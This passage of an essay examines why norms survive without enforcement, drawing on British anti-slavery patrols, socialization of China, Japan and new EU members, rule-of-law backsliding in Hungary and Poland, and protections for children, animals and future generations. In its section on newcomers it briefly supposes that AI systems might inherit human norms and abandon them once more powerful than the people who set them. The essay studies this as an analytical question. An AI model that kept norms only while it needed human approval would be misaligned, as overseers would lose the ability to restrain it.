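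Many Dissenters, like evangelicals within the Church of England, also believed that God punished nations for their sins. In 1807 James Stephen told his readers to look to Africa and the West Indies for the sources of God's anger with Britain. People who expected national ruin considered the loss of a sugar market a minor concern.

Kaufmann and Pape therefore reject a cosmopolitan explanation, in which people act because they believe their obligations to all human beings override those to their own country or church. People had believed for decades that slavery violated a universal right to liberty, but no one had acted on that belief. The abolitionists knew little about African cultures, had little respect for them, and hoped to turn freed slaves into pious Christians and docile workers. Foreign activists contributed little after the earliest years, and the movement's association with revolutionary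 France set it back by more than a decade. *The Moral Geography of British Anti-Slavery Responsibilities* (2012) similarly finds that a sense of national complicity was crucial in getting individuals to sign petitions or give up slave-grown produce.

The fear of divine punishment depended on a belief that Africans mattered, because slavery could be a national sin only if it wronged the slaves. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789 because it was inhumane, although they expected to lose exports to Africa. A universal principle seems to have been necessary, but too weak by itself to make a country sacrifice so much.

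The abolitionists were always a minority, so they needed allies. In an ordinary logroll, politicians support each other's favourite causes. But the "Saints", as critics called the abolitionists, would not compromise on slavery and were too divided on other issues to offer their votes in return. Kaufmann and Pape therefore call their alliances "saintly logrolls". A governing faction that adopted their cause could gain only legitimacy or electoral support.

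Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 mainly to gain legitimacy. The House of Commons had only about thirty committed Saints, as the evangelical abolitionists were known, but some 390,000 people had petitioned Parliament against the trade in 1791–92, more than had elected that Parliament. By conceding abolition, conservatives could appear responsive to the public without sharing power at home. The Whigs, who led the government that passed the ban, wanted wider reforms, and abolition was the one that met least resistance.

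After the electoral reform of 1832, the Dissenters also had votes. They made up about 21 percent of the electorate, more than the 4 to 16 percent of the vote that separated the two main parties in elections from 1835 to 1857. In 1841 the Whig government proposed to end the extra duties on foreign sugar, much of it grown by slaves. The Conservative leader, Robert Peel, sided with the abolitionists, 33 Whig MPs deserted their party, and the government fell.

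### The challenge to the patrols

By the late 1840s critics of the patrols could point to three decades of poor results. In March 1848, according to Hansard, one speaker told the Commons that Britain had spent "blood and treasure" in vain and had made the trade larger and crueller. William Hutt, the leading critic, also argued in a speech recorded in Hansard that Britain had no authority to enforce rules of conduct on other nations.

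In March 1850 Hutt proposed giving up the treaties that prevented Britain from recalling the African squadron. The Commons rejected his motion, partly because some members thought abandoning the campaign after so long would damage national prestige.

*The long campaign*, by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, examines the votes on ending the patrols. According to Marginal Revolution, the paper finds that ideology, meaning principled opposition to the slave trade, was the main reason for supporting the patrols. At their peak, in the late 1840s and early 1850s, the patrols occupied more than 14 percent of the fleet, and Britain got no direct economic benefit from them.

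However, the prime minister, Lord John Russell, had made the 1850 motion a matter of confidence. The Spectator's *News of the Week* complained that the House had decided it on an irrelevant issue instead of its merits. Members who voted for the patrols were also voting to keep Russell in office, so some may have acted from party loyalty. Unless Gwee and Tan's analysis separates party loyalty from conviction, this vote is weaker evidence of conviction than a free vote would have been. Russell's tactic suggests that he feared losing, but also that he cared enough about the patrols to risk his government for them.

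A vote against the patrols did not necessarily mean support for the slave trade. William Gladstone, whose sympathies The Spectator described as anti-slavery, argued for withdrawing the patrols because he thought the policy had failed. In 1858 Hutt considered another resolution, but Hansard's *The slave trade resolution* records that he held back, partly to avoid embarrassing the government during delicate negotiations.

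Britain also used fewer ships to suppress the trade when it needed them elsewhere. Eltis, whom Lester quotes, found that the squadron shrank sharply in 1840, as the navy prepared for the Opium War, and again during the Crimean War. Even then, Britain kept some ships on patrol.

### Force, forced labour and empire

The navy captured about 1,600 ships and took some 150,000 people off them. Lester objects to the claim that it freed them. Under the act of 1807, officials could enlist the captives or bind them to unpaid work for up to fourteen years. At least 8,000 went into British regiments and the navy. Britain later transported about 15,000 from Sierra Leone to the West Indies, where emancipation had left planters short of labour. War on the Rocks, introducing historian Maeve Ryan's book on the campaign, calls the official "disposal" of captives morally complicated. The norm kept these people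 from being sold in the Americas but did not protect them from forced labour under British rule.

Lester also cites Kaufmann and Pape to support the view that the campaign was mostly self-interested humanitarianism. That view fits their account of the politicians, who wanted legitimacy and votes, but it doesn't fit the Dissenters, who shared the material losses and gained little from the policy except political influence.

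*Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* disputes the popular story that British gunboats alone ended the slave trade to Brazil. Brazil outlawed the trade in 1831, but the law was ineffective and the trade grew. An 1850 law succeeded partly because the Brazilian state had become more capable and its leaders had come to see their interests differently. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with eliminating about 80 percent of the Atlantic trade, but they include the effect of Brazil and Cuba enforcing their own bans, which they attribute to British coercion.

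The campaign also led Britain to take territory. Britain intervened in Lagos in 1851 to install a more cooperative ruler and annexed it ten years later. In July 1850, according to Hansard, an MP objected that funding five settlements on the African coast would extend British territory there in the name of suppressing the trade. Kaufmann and Pape doubt that empire was the motive, because the West African bases had almost no use besides suppressing the trade until the 1880s.

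### Why the policy lasted when it cost money

Britain could have given up its opposition to the Atlantic slave trade. France had abolished slavery and the slave trade in the 1790s and restored both in 1802. The United States banned the import of enslaved people in 1808 but did almost nothing until 1862 to stop foreign slavers from using its flag.

But the norm still had its original support in Britain, which came from Dissenters and from politicians who needed their approval, and which grew stronger after 1832. The campaign shows a state restraining itself at a material cost, which counts against the strong realist claim that norms have no effect of their own, but it does not show a norm outliving its original support.

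Institutions and individuals helped as well. The Foreign Office set up a Slave Trade Department in 1821, and committed abolitionists held senior posts in government. Kaufmann and Pape put the planters' core support in the Commons at 35 to 56 members in the mid-1820s. By 1833 it had fallen to between 12 and 19. Abolition probably contributed to this decline by weakening the islands' economy, much as British free trade strengthened its own supporters in Krasner's account.

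Abolitionists lost when their policy became expensive for ordinary consumers. Protecting sugar grown by free labour cost British consumers £5 million to £5.5 million a year between 1835 and 1846, roughly 1 percent of national income. In 1846, after the only mass mobilization against the abolitionists' demands in these decades, Parliament equalized the duties on free-grown and slave-grown sugar. Demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba rose, and by the late 1840s traders were taking more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa. Britain kept the patrols, which cost far less than protecting free-grown sugar had.

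### Why the ban outlasted British naval supremacy

The Atlantic slave trade has not returned, even though Britain accepted parity with the United States in battleships in 1922 and long ago stopped policing the ocean for slavers. British power can't explain this. The importing countries had closed their markets to the trade, and they then abolished slavery itself, in the United States in 1865, Cuba in 1886 and Brazil in 1888. After that, slave traders had no legal buyers in the Americas.

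The ban on the Atlantic trade has therefore become largely obsolete, and states' compliance with it is weak evidence of how they would behave if they badly wanted forced labour. Nazi Germany wanted it during the Second World War and deported millions of foreign civilians to work under compulsion. The Allies prosecuted German leaders at Nuremberg for deportation to slave labour, but only after winning the war.

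## States that join norms they did not make

Britain spent decades enforcing a ban it had adopted itself, with voters who believed in it. But power can pass to newcomers, such as rising states or perhaps one day AI systems, that had no part in making the norms they inherit. Newcomers usually accept a group's rules while they are weak and want something from its members. Whether they keep the rules once they have what they wanted, or have become more powerful than the group, depends partly on how they learned them.

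### How newcomers learn

Socialization is the process by which a newcomer adopts the norms of a group it joins. In *Social States* (2008), Alastair Iain Johnston uses it to explain why states sometimes cooperate when doing so does not serve their material power. He distinguishes three mechanisms. In *mimicking*, a newcomer copies what others do because it doesn't yet know how to behave. Under *social influence*, it conforms to win status and praise or to avoid shame, whatever it privately thinks. *Persuasion* changes its officials' minds about what is right or wise.

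Mimicry, social influence and persuasion should differ in how long they keep a newcomer following a norm. A newcomer has less reason to mimic others once it understands the setting, though copied routines can become habits. Social influence should last as long as the newcomer cares what the group thinks of it. Only persuasion gives the newcomer a reason to follow the norm once it stops caring.

Johnston studied Chinese diplomats in arms-control and security bodies between 1980 and 2000. China joined the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in 1980 with little experience of such talks. Its diplomats learned to write statements and working papers as other delegations did. The government built up a staff of arms-control specialists for this work, and they later had a stake in continuing it.

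Johnston's main evidence for social influence is China's decision to sign the nuclear test ban treaty in September 1996. China had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than a thousand, so the ban preserved a large American lead in warhead design. Nobody paid China to accept this or threatened it with serious sanctions. Johnston concludes that Chinese leaders did not want to be seen blocking a treaty that most of the world supported, including the developing countries whose good opinion they valued.

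Johnston's example of persuasion is the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue that Southeast Asian states founded in 1994. China at first suspected that other members would use the forum against it. By 1997 China was co-chairing a meeting on confidence-building, and some of the Chinese officials who handled the forum were arguing at home that cooperation could make states more secure. These officials were a small group in the foreign ministry, and Johnston could not study the army or the top leadership as closely.

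China's later conduct suggests that it absorbed the lessons more fully in some areas than in others. It has announced no nuclear test since 1996, though the United States has accused it of small secret ones, which it denies. China has never ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but neither has the United States. China has maintained this restraint while becoming far more powerful, even though new tests could probably help it improve its warheads. But a Chinese test would encourage other countries to resume testing, so self-interest may explain part of the restraint.

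China has shown less restraint toward its weaker neighbours. In 2002 it signed a declaration with the ASEAN states promising self-restraint in the South China Sea. From 2013 it built artificial islands there and put military bases on them. In 2016 it rejected an international tribunal's ruling that most of its claims there were unlawful. It still attends the forum's meetings. The officials whom the forum persuaded either did not decide policy on the islands or did not think cooperative security ruled out building them.

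### When elites come to believe

*Socialization and hegemonic power* (Ikenberry and Kupchan, 1990) argues that a hegemon rules by rewarding and punishing the leaders of weaker states and also by changing what they believe. This makes its order easier to maintain, because leaders who share its ideals need less watching.

They offer three hypotheses about when this happens. Socialization occurs mainly after wars and political crises, when the international order is in flux and a country's old ruling coalition has lost its legitimacy. Socialization has to reach elites, since public enthusiasm has little effect on policy if the people in office do not share it. And belief usually follows coercion or material inducement, as leaders first change their policies and then come to accept the ideas behind them, partly to justify what they have already done.

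West Germany and Japan after 1945 fit all three hypotheses. Defeat had discredited their previous rulers, the occupying powers rewrote their institutions, and a new political class built careers on them. The third hypothesis is also consistent with Hurd's view that rules often begin in force and acquire legitimacy later. It is harder to reconcile with the Kuba study, in which descendants of people who had lived under strong enforcement followed rules less scrupulously. The difference may arise because elites who administer a rule, unlike people who merely obey it, have to defend it in public.

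The theory also implies that if elites convert during a crisis because their old ideas have failed, another crisis may discredit the new ones.

### What moved governments before they joined the European Union

The enlargement of the European Union is a good test because we can date the change in incentives. Candidates had to adopt EU law and meet political conditions to become members. Eight formerly communist countries joined on 1 May 2004, and Bulgaria and Romania followed in 2007. Once a country had joined, the EU could no longer withhold membership from it.

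In *International Actors on the Domestic Scene*, Kelley (2004) examined what had influenced governments before accession. She divided the treatment of ethnic minorities in Latvia, Estonia, Slovakia and Romania during the 1990s into 64 cases, each covering one issue under one government. The minorities were Russian-speakers in the two Baltic states and Hungarians in the other two. Whenever European institutions got involved, they tried to persuade or shame the government, and in 19 cases they also explicitly made admission depend on a policy.

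| Involvement of European institutions | Cases | Law met international standards | Law partly met them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Persuasion and social influence only | 25 | 2 | 5 |
| The same, with membership at stake | 19 | 14 | 2 |

Persuasion and shaming alone worked little better than no involvement. Using a statistical model, Kelley estimates that where domestic opposition was strong, the chance of a law that fully met the standards was 3 percent when institutions relied on persuasion and 57 percent when they also offered membership. A member of the Estonian parliament told her that she had changed her vote on citizenship for stateless children because of the link to EU membership. Kelley still credits persuasion with shaping the details of many laws.

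Kelley measured laws, which don't show whether a government changed its mind. A government could have been persuaded without changing its policy or, even more likely, have changed its policy without being persuaded. Most of these concessions look like reluctant bargains. Schimmelfennig (2005), in *Strategic Calculation and International Socialization*, likewise treats socialization in the region as reinforcement, in which continued compliance depends on what governments gain and lose by it over a long period. Both accounts suggest that the new members would comply less once the reward was gone.

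### After accession

The eastern European states that joined the EU mostly kept complying after they joined, at least with ordinary EU law. Sedelmeier's *After conditionality* (2008) used infringement data to show that virtually all of the new members did better than virtually all of the old ones during the newcomers' first four years. *Larger and more law abiding?* (Börzel and Sedelmeier 2017) extended the comparison to 2015 and to earlier enlargements. It counted reasoned opinions, the formal warnings that the European Commission issues when it cannot settle a breach informally, and compared each group of newcomers with the median of the existing members. By their sixth year, Greece, Spain and Portugal, which joined in the 1980s, had more than twice as many warnings as the older members. The eastern members had fewer than the older members, even though their administrations were as weak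 as those of the 1980s entrants and they had less money.

Börzel and Sedelmeier consider several explanations for the eastern members' good compliance with EU rules. Newcomers might comply well only at first, but in earlier enlargements the pattern of the first ten years mostly continued. Exemptions are unlikely to explain the good record, since the eastern members received few lasting ones. These states might also pass laws and then ignore them. *Capitalist diversity and compliance* (Ademmer 2018) summarizes research that found good formal adoption but weaker practice. Börzel and Sedelmeier cite a comparison of 24 directives that found this gap no wider in the east than in the west, except in social policy.

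They think the conditions set before accession had a lasting effect. Candidates had to create specialized offices to turn large amounts of EU law into national law quickly, and the offices remained. Through years of progress reports, politicians who favoured integration also learned to see compliance as the mark of a deserving member. The statistical support is modest. Having faced such conditions was associated with better compliance in only some of their models, and they acknowledge that the figures cannot separate the effect of the conditions from that of anything else peculiar to the eastern enlargement.

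This record shows that compliance can outlast the reward that first produced it, but it does not show that compliance can last without any incentive. A member that breaks EU law can still face court cases and fines, and its firms want access to the common market. A self-interested state would be expected to comply well under those conditions.

The minority laws are closer to a test of restraint, because the EU has much less power to enforce them against a member. Estonia and Latvia kept the easier citizenship rules for stateless children and later extended them. Since 2016 in Estonia and 2020 in Latvia, children born to long-resident stateless parents have generally received citizenship automatically. By then few newborns were affected, so the extension required little of the majority. Latvia was less accommodating on schooling. Kelley notes that its 1998 education law reflected little of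 the advice it had received from Europe's commissioner for minorities. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Latvia's government came to see Russian-language schooling as a danger, and the country passed a law to end it by 2025.

### Hungary and Poland

Independent courts and limits on the ruling party were also conditions of EU membership, but the EU had only a weak means of defending them once a country had joined. Article 7 of its treaty lets members suspend a country's votes only after all the others agree that it has seriously and persistently breached the EU's values. Hungary and Poland could each block that finding against the other.

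Viktor Orbán won a two-thirds majority in Hungary in 2010, six years after the country joined the EU, and used it to write a new constitution and fill the courts and other supervisory bodies with loyalists. In Poland, the Law and Justice party took power in 2015. *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?* (Szczerbiak, 2026) describes how the party refused to recognize judges whom the outgoing parliament had rushed onto the constitutional tribunal, and then ignored the tribunal's ruling that three of those appointments were lawful. In 2017 and 2018 the party gave politicians control over the council that nominates judges.

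Both governments continued to comply with much of the EU's economic law while they did this. Börzel and Sedelmeier attribute the contrast partly to the EU's leverage, since a government could weaken its courts and still enjoy the benefits of membership. This is fairly strong evidence that accession had not persuaded these parties, because the norm did not restrain them once the reward was gone and they could break it and expected to gain by doing so. But most of the other new members lost the same reward without going nearly as far, and the comparison doesn't show whether the norm held their governments back or they lacked Orbán's majority.

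The EU then tried to regain its earlier leverage by withholding money. In 2022 it suspended 55 percent of the cohesion funds set aside for Hungary, according to Il Foglio's *Funds released to Hungary* (2026). Orbán's government made enough changes to recover about $12.1 billion a year later, the Los Angeles Times reported in *European Union unlocks billions in funding for Hungary after rapid reforms* (2026). But the government kept most of its system until it lost the April 2026 election, when Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which had campaigned partly on closer ties with the EU, won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament.

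In May, less than three weeks after Magyar took office, the Commission agreed to unlock about $19 billion. Hungary joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office in August. Balázs Orbán, an opposition member of parliament and former aide to Viktor Orbán, asked what had changed and said Brussels was rewarding political obedience, according to *Magyar jak Tusk "przywrócił praworządność", nic nie robiąc?* on wPolityce, a site sympathetic to Law and Justice. His complaint had some merit in May but less by September, after Hungary had strengthened its anti-corruption authority and tightened its procurement rules. N1's *Prvih šest mjeseci Magyarove vlasti* raises the concern that the new government may itself be overstepping the rule of law it says it is restoring.

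Restoring a norm has been harder in Poland. Donald Tusk's coalition has governed since 2023 but lacks the 60 percent of votes needed to override a presidential veto. In February 2026, President Karol Nawrocki, an ally of Law and Justice, vetoed a bill that would have let judges choose the judicial council again, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Poland's president vetoes bill restoring courts' independence* (2026). On 30 November he vetoed another bill, on the status of about 3,000 judges whom the disputed council had nominated. Notes From Poland's *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges* (2026) quotes his objection that it would "divide judges into better and worse".

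Tusk's government has refused to publish the constitutional tribunal's rulings. When Nawrocki would not swear in five new members, the government had them take the oath in parliament. At the end of October, one of the five declared the tribunal's president suspended and took temporary control. The government says these steps are necessary to repair a captured court, while its opponents call them a coup. Szczerbiak fears that judges' authority will come to depend on which party people support.

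Both Polish camps say they are defending the constitution, so in Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms they dispute how the norm applies, and its validity looks secure. That is little help to a litigant who cannot tell whether a judgment will stand. Poland and Hungary also show that a norm can be much easier to dismantle than to rebuild by the same rules. Hungary's new government could move quickly only because it won the kind of majority that had let Orbán dismantle the norm.

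### Japan learns both sets of rules

European governments could not expel any member state, but they could at least withhold money from Hungary and Poland. A newcomer that becomes a great power is harder to influence. Japan became one within two generations of accepting Western rules.

Under treaties that Western powers imposed from 1858, foreigners in Japan answered to their own consuls, and Japan could not set its own tariffs. The powers justified this by a "standard of civilization" that Japan supposedly did not meet. To meet it, Japan adopted a constitution and Western-style legal codes, sent lawyers with its armies, and treated tens of thousands of Russian prisoners well in the war of 1904–05. Consular courts ended in 1899, and Japan recovered control of its tariffs in 1911.

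In 1876 Japan used the threat of force to impose a treaty on Korea that gave Japanese residents the same legal privileges Westerners had in Japan. It took Taiwan from China in 1895 and annexed Korea in 1910. Shogo Suzuki argues in *Civilization and Empire* (2009) that this expansion was a result of successful socialization. In his account, European international society had rules of equality and restraint among "civilized" states but used coercion against everyone else. Japan learned both practices, and learned that having colonies was one way a state showed it was "civilized".

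Suzuki's account blames Japan's early imperialism on what Japan learned from Europe rather than on Japan itself. The norm as Europeans practised it did not cover Korea, so Japan could follow it and still conquer a neighbour. Britain, Japan's ally from 1902, did not object. Japan would probably have had strategic reasons to want Korea anyway, mainly fear of Russia, so we can't be sure how much it learned from Europe and how much it would have worked out alone.

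Ayşe Zarakol argues in *After Defeat* (2011) that states that joined international society late and as outsiders, such as Turkey, Japan and Russia, absorbed the standards by which the West judged them inferior, and that their foreign policies then revolved around escaping the stigma. Japan did not gain full acceptance. Its proposal to affirm racial equality in the League of Nations covenant won 11 of 17 votes at the Paris peace conference in 1919, but Woodrow Wilson, as chair, ruled that it needed unanimity. In 1924 the United States barred Japanese immigrants.

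Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and left the League of Nations after its assembly condemned the occupation in 1933. It had signed the 1929 Geneva Convention on prisoners of war but never ratified it. By the Tokyo tribunal's figures, about 27 percent of American and British Commonwealth prisoners died in Japanese hands during the Second World War. The same army had shown in 1905 that it knew how to treat prisoners, but at that time it was trying to impress Western powers whose approval Japan needed. By 1941 Japan was at war with those powers and had announced an Asian order of its own, with Japan at the top. The army had also come to regard surrender as shameful, which helps explain the difference.

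Newcomers who rewrite the rules do not always harm weak states. The United States was also a latecomer among the great powers, and after 1945 it used its position to uphold the norm against conquest.

### When newcomers keep a norm

The desire for status restrained Japan while it expected good conduct to earn equal treatment, and it restrained China in 1996, when a popular treaty was at stake. This incentive weakens if the group keeps changing the standard or never intends to admit the newcomer fully. The snubs of 1919 and 1924 made it harder for Japanese liberals to argue that following Western rules would benefit Japan. That doesn't prove the snubs caused the conquests of the 1930s, and the Depression and the army's growing independence from civilian control probably mattered more.

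A newcomer is more likely to keep a norm if some of its own people gain from it. In the new EU members, exporters and specialized officials had reasons to defend EU law whichever party was in power. Independent courts had fewer immediate beneficiaries, although many Polish judges resisted their government's changes to the courts. Voters in Poland and Hungary eventually removed the governments responsible for such changes. In Japan, the liberals who supported cooperation with the West lost power after 1931, and military officers murdered a prime minister in 1932.

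Time alone seems to do less to entrench norms than theories of internalization suggest. Börzel and Sedelmeier point out that three of the EU's founding members have consistently bad compliance records after more than half a century. Hungary's reversal began only six years after accession and Poland's after eleven, so too little time could explain both. But Japan had much longer. Its army massacred Chinese prisoners and civilians at Port Arthur in 1894 but treated Russian prisoners well a decade later, and even that selective restraint did not last, despite more than three further decades as a great power.

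A newcomer's need for recognition matters most if it ends up stronger than the states that taught it the norms. Suppose a rising state, East, wants to join the circle of North and South, and would gain 20 by seizing Middle. East will leave Middle alone if membership is worth 30 to it and the others would expel it for the seizure. But East may grow until the others need its trade more than it needs their approval. If membership is then worth only 10, East will take Middle, even though its view of right and wrong has not changed.

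Japan after 1945 is the most encouraging case of a powerful newcomer, since it became the world's second-largest economy by the late 1960s and has not gone to war for territory. But it relied on American protection throughout, its exporters depended on foreign markets, and much of its public was attached to the pacifist constitution. Nobody has seen how a wealthy Japan would behave without those restraints.

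## Protection without bargaining power: children, animals and future generations

China, Japan and the new EU members all had something that older members wanted, if only their cooperation. Children, animals and people not yet born have never been able to threaten the adults who decide how to treat them, and have had little to offer in a bargain. Adults protect them anyway, to very different degrees. Since this protection never depended on the power of those it protects, it must rest on what the adults want or believe.

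### Children in the mills

Britain's first factory law, passed in 1802, limited the working day of apprentices in mills to twelve hours. These apprentices were orphans and other poor children whom parishes had sent to the mills, often far from home, and they had hardly anyone to speak for them. The law's sponsor, the elder Sir Robert Peel, owned mills and employed such children himself. The law left enforcement to unpaid local visitors, and mill owners mostly ignored it.

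The Factory Act of 1833 had more effect than earlier factory acts because it created paid inspectors. It banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited those under thirteen to 48 hours a week. In the moral account of this reform, Parliament acted because the public was horrified by conditions in the mills. Richard Oastler, an estate manager in Yorkshire, had compared them to colonial slavery in a newspaper letter of 1830, and a parliamentary committee had published workers' testimony about being beaten and injured as children.

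But adult workers also stood to gain from limits on children's hours. A spinner could not run his machines without children to mend broken threads, so limiting their hours might shorten his own day. Workers' committees campaigned for a bill that would have limited everyone under eighteen to ten hours a day. The 1833 act instead set a shorter limit for the youngest children but let owners employ children in relays. Adults could therefore work as long as before, and the campaigners were bitterly disappointed.

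### When adult workers gain from a ban

Doepke and Zilibotti (2005), in *The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation*, build a theory on the interests of unskilled adult workers. Children compete with these workers for jobs, so a ban on child labour raises adult wages. But workers whose own children have jobs lose the children's earnings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adult earns 20 a week, each working child earns 4, and a ban would raise the adult wage to 26. The income of a family with one working child would rise from 24 to 26, so the family would support the ban. The income of a family with three would fall from 32 to 26, so that family would oppose it.

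In one theory of child labour bans, parents decide how many children to have long before they know whether there will be a ban, and that decision commits them to supporting or opposing one. If they expect their children to work, they have many and come to depend on their wages. If they expect to send them to school, they have few and gain from keeping other people's children out of the labour market. Two otherwise similar countries can therefore differ indefinitely, one with child labour and the other without. New technology can lead to a ban by making skills more valuable, so that parents have smaller families and more of them support a ban.

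Under this theory, a ban on child labor might last even if adults care nothing for other people's children, because parents who cannot send their children to work have fewer children and so would gain little from repeal. But this holds only while adult workers have political influence and children could still undercut their wages.

This explanation fits later British laws better than the act of 1833. Many urban working men gained the vote in 1867, British birth rates began a lasting fall in the 1870s, and Parliament made schooling compulsory in 1880. In 1833 few workers could vote, and Parliament represented landowners and employers, some of whom had their own interests at stake. The economist Howard Marvel argued in 1977 that the act favoured large steam-powered mills over water-powered rivals, which needed to work long hours when the streams were high.

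Doepke and Krueger argue in *Origins and Consequences of Child Labor Restrictions* that even where an unregulated market is inefficient, there are usually better remedies than a ban, so they look for political and economic reasons why bans emerge and persist. But a ban's inefficiency is weak evidence of self-interest, because people who think child labour is wrong would also want to ban it.

The moral account better explains the protection of the small boys whom British sweeps sent up chimneys. Adults were too big to compete for the work, so a ban would hardly have raised anyone's wages. Parliament passed laws to protect the boys in 1788, 1834, 1840 and 1864, but they had little effect, partly because householders and local magistrates did not want to alter awkward flues. In 1875, after an inquest into the death of a boy named George Brewster, Parliament required sweeps to obtain a licence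 from the police, and the practice soon ended. Self-interest does not explain why reformers kept returning to the subject. But reform took almost ninety years, even though long-handled brushes were available for most of that time and switching to them would have been only a fairly small inconvenience.

### Working children whom the law does not reach

Doepke and Zilibotti acknowledge that child labour sometimes declined before the law restricted it, as technology and living standards improved. But they think strictly enforced laws on schooling and minimum ages were decisive in ending it. Such laws work poorly on farms and in family businesses. The International Labour Organization and UNICEF estimated that 138 million children were in child labour in 2024, about three-fifths of them in agriculture.

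Doepke and Zilibotti (2009) argue in *Do International Labor Standards Contribute to the Persistence of the Child Labor Problem?* that boycotts and international labour standards tend to reduce support within developing countries for a national ban on child labour. If foreigners refuse to buy goods made by children, the children may move from export industries to work where they do not compete with adult wage earners. Those adults then have less reason to demand a ban that would cover all children.

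Most children have parents who can vote, and will be able to vote one day, which gives politicians some reason to listen. Migrant children who live apart from their parents may have neither advantage. In 2023 a company that cleaned American slaughterhouses paid $1.5 million in penalties for employing at least 102 children aged 13 to 17 in dangerous jobs, many of them on night shifts. Journalists found migrant children, many of whom had entered the country without their parents, doing similar work across the United States. That year Arkansas stopped requiring children under 16 to obtain a work permit.

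### Cruelty laws and farms

Some writers on AI compare future humans to animals, which never gain the vote and whose owners often profit from treatment that harms them. The first anti-cruelty laws required little sacrifice from legislators. In 1822 Britain's Parliament made it an offence to treat cattle cruelly, and in 1835 it banned bull-baiting, a popular amusement of the poor. Fox-hunting, which many landowners enjoyed, remained legal in England and Wales until 2005.

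All fifty American states now treat some forms of cruelty to animals as a felony, but most exempt customary farming practices. Someone who kept a dog for months in a crate too small for it to turn around could face prosecution, yet many farms keep pregnant sows that way. Federal law requires slaughterhouses to make cattle and pigs insensible to pain before killing them, but the government does not apply the rule to chickens, of which Americans slaughter more than nine billion a year. Worldwide, people kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food.

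Whales have much stronger protection, since the 1982 moratorium bans all commercial whaling. Most of the governments that voted for it had little to lose. Britain had stopped whaling in 1963, the United States in the early 1970s and Australia in 1978, after hunters had depleted many whale populations and cheaper oils had replaced whale oil. Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union still had whaling fleets and voted against the ban. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 under a formal objection that exempted it.

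Even among the remaining whalers, the market has sometimes protected whales when the norm did not. Iceland's only company that hunts fin whales cancelled its 2025 season because of poor prices in Japan. But economics does not explain why governments without whalers wanted a ban. Many of their voters had come to admire whales, and the American government was willing to threaten friendly countries with sanctions to protect them.

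### California's pork law and the attempts to override it

California's Proposition 12 gives better evidence of what people will pay to protect animals they eat. Humane World for Animals' *In win for animals, the Save Our Bacon Act is excluded* (2026) reports that it won 63 percent of the vote in the 2018 referendum, with more than 7.5 million votes. The law bans the sale of pork, veal and eggs from farms that confine breeding pigs, calves or hens too tightly. *Remove Section 12006 and Rep. Gosar's Amendment # 16 from Farm Bill* (2026), a campaign page, quotes its definition, which requires that an animal be able to lie down, stand up, extend its limbs and turn around freely.

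Shoppers pay part of the cost. The National Pork Producers Council, which opposes Proposition 12, cites a North Dakota State University study that found California prices for the products the law covers rose nearly 20 percent (Straight Arrow News, *The $30M fight over pigs, pork and state power*, 2026). Critics call that figure overstated. But California imports almost all its pork, so most of the farmers who had to rebuild their barns lived in other states and had no vote on the law. Californians have been less willing to restrict farms near them. In 2024 about 85 percent of voters in Sonoma County, north of San Francisco, rejected a ban on large animal farms there. That proposal went further than Proposition 12, so the two votes are not strictly comparable.

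After the US Supreme Court upheld California's Proposition 12 by five votes to four in 2023, Republicans in Congress introduced a bill to override it. They revived the attempt in July 2025 as the Save Our Bacon Act, which would stop states from setting housing standards for animals raised outside their borders. In April 2026 the House of Representatives passed a farm bill containing the measure by 224 votes to 200. Vet Times' *Farm Bill advances without controversial act amid welfare row* (2026) reports that the Senate agriculture committee advanced its version in September without the measure, although senators could still add it later. John Boozman, the committee's Republican chair, said he did not think a single Democrat would vote for a bill that included it. The American Veterinary Medical Association supports the override, arguing that California's requirements are not scientifically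 based and limit vets' ability to suit care to the animal.

Some of the law's defenders are pig farmers. Mother Jones' *"Save Our Bacon" act would bar states from regulating factory farm cruelty* (2026) describes the American Meat Producers Association, a trade group founded in 2025 that opposes the act because its members can sell crate-free pork at a premium. One member speaks of a "civil war" among producers. The US Department of Agriculture found that 27 percent of hog farmers already comply with the California standard. In KRCU's *MO Farmer Says 'Save Our Bacon Act' Threatens Emerging Pork Markets* (2026), the Missouri farmer Russ Kremer says the share of farms that qualify has risen from 8 or 9 percent to 40 percent. Kremer manages a network of pork farmers, so he has an interest in a high figure.

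If Proposition 12 survives, these farmers' investments will be part of the reason. Its survival would be good for sows but weak evidence of moral restraint, because the law now has supporters who profit from it. Their financial interest is also limited to sow housing. Proposition 12 sets no space requirements for chickens raised for meat or pigs fattened for slaughter.

### Offices for people not yet born

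Many constitutions mention future generations, who will include the descendants of today's voters. Renan Araújo and Leonie Koessler counted 81 such constitutions in 2021, about two-fifths of the world's total. These clauses have little effect unless a living person can invoke them, so Israel, Hungary and Wales created commissioners to represent future generations.

| | Israel | Hungary | Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
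| Year of the law | 2001 | 2007 | 2015 |
| Strongest power | Delaying bills while it assessed them | Going to court against polluters | Making recommendations that public bodies must answer |
| What happened | Parliament abolished it after one term | Parliament made the commissioner a deputy in a larger office in 2012 | Still operating |

The Israeli commission examined bills in the Knesset, the country's parliament. The commission says in a paper published by the World Future Council (2016) that it could also initiate bills. Its influence came mainly from its right to enough time to prepare an opinion, which could delay a vote. *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights* (Krajnyák, 2023) calls this an informal veto and says the commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, did not hesitate to maintain his strong bargaining position. Shoham himself said he used the power rarely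 and behind the scenes, because delay risked antagonizing every side.

The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) attributes the commission's abolition to its cost and to Knesset members' feeling that it had too much authority to interfere in their work. One member complained that an outsider was "depriving us of our role". The commission was supposed to slow down politicians who thought only of the next election, but those politicians could vote to end it. Five members from several parties later proposed a new commission in the Knesset's *הצעת חוק נציבות הדורות הבאים* (2021) ("Future Generations Commission Bill"), without success.

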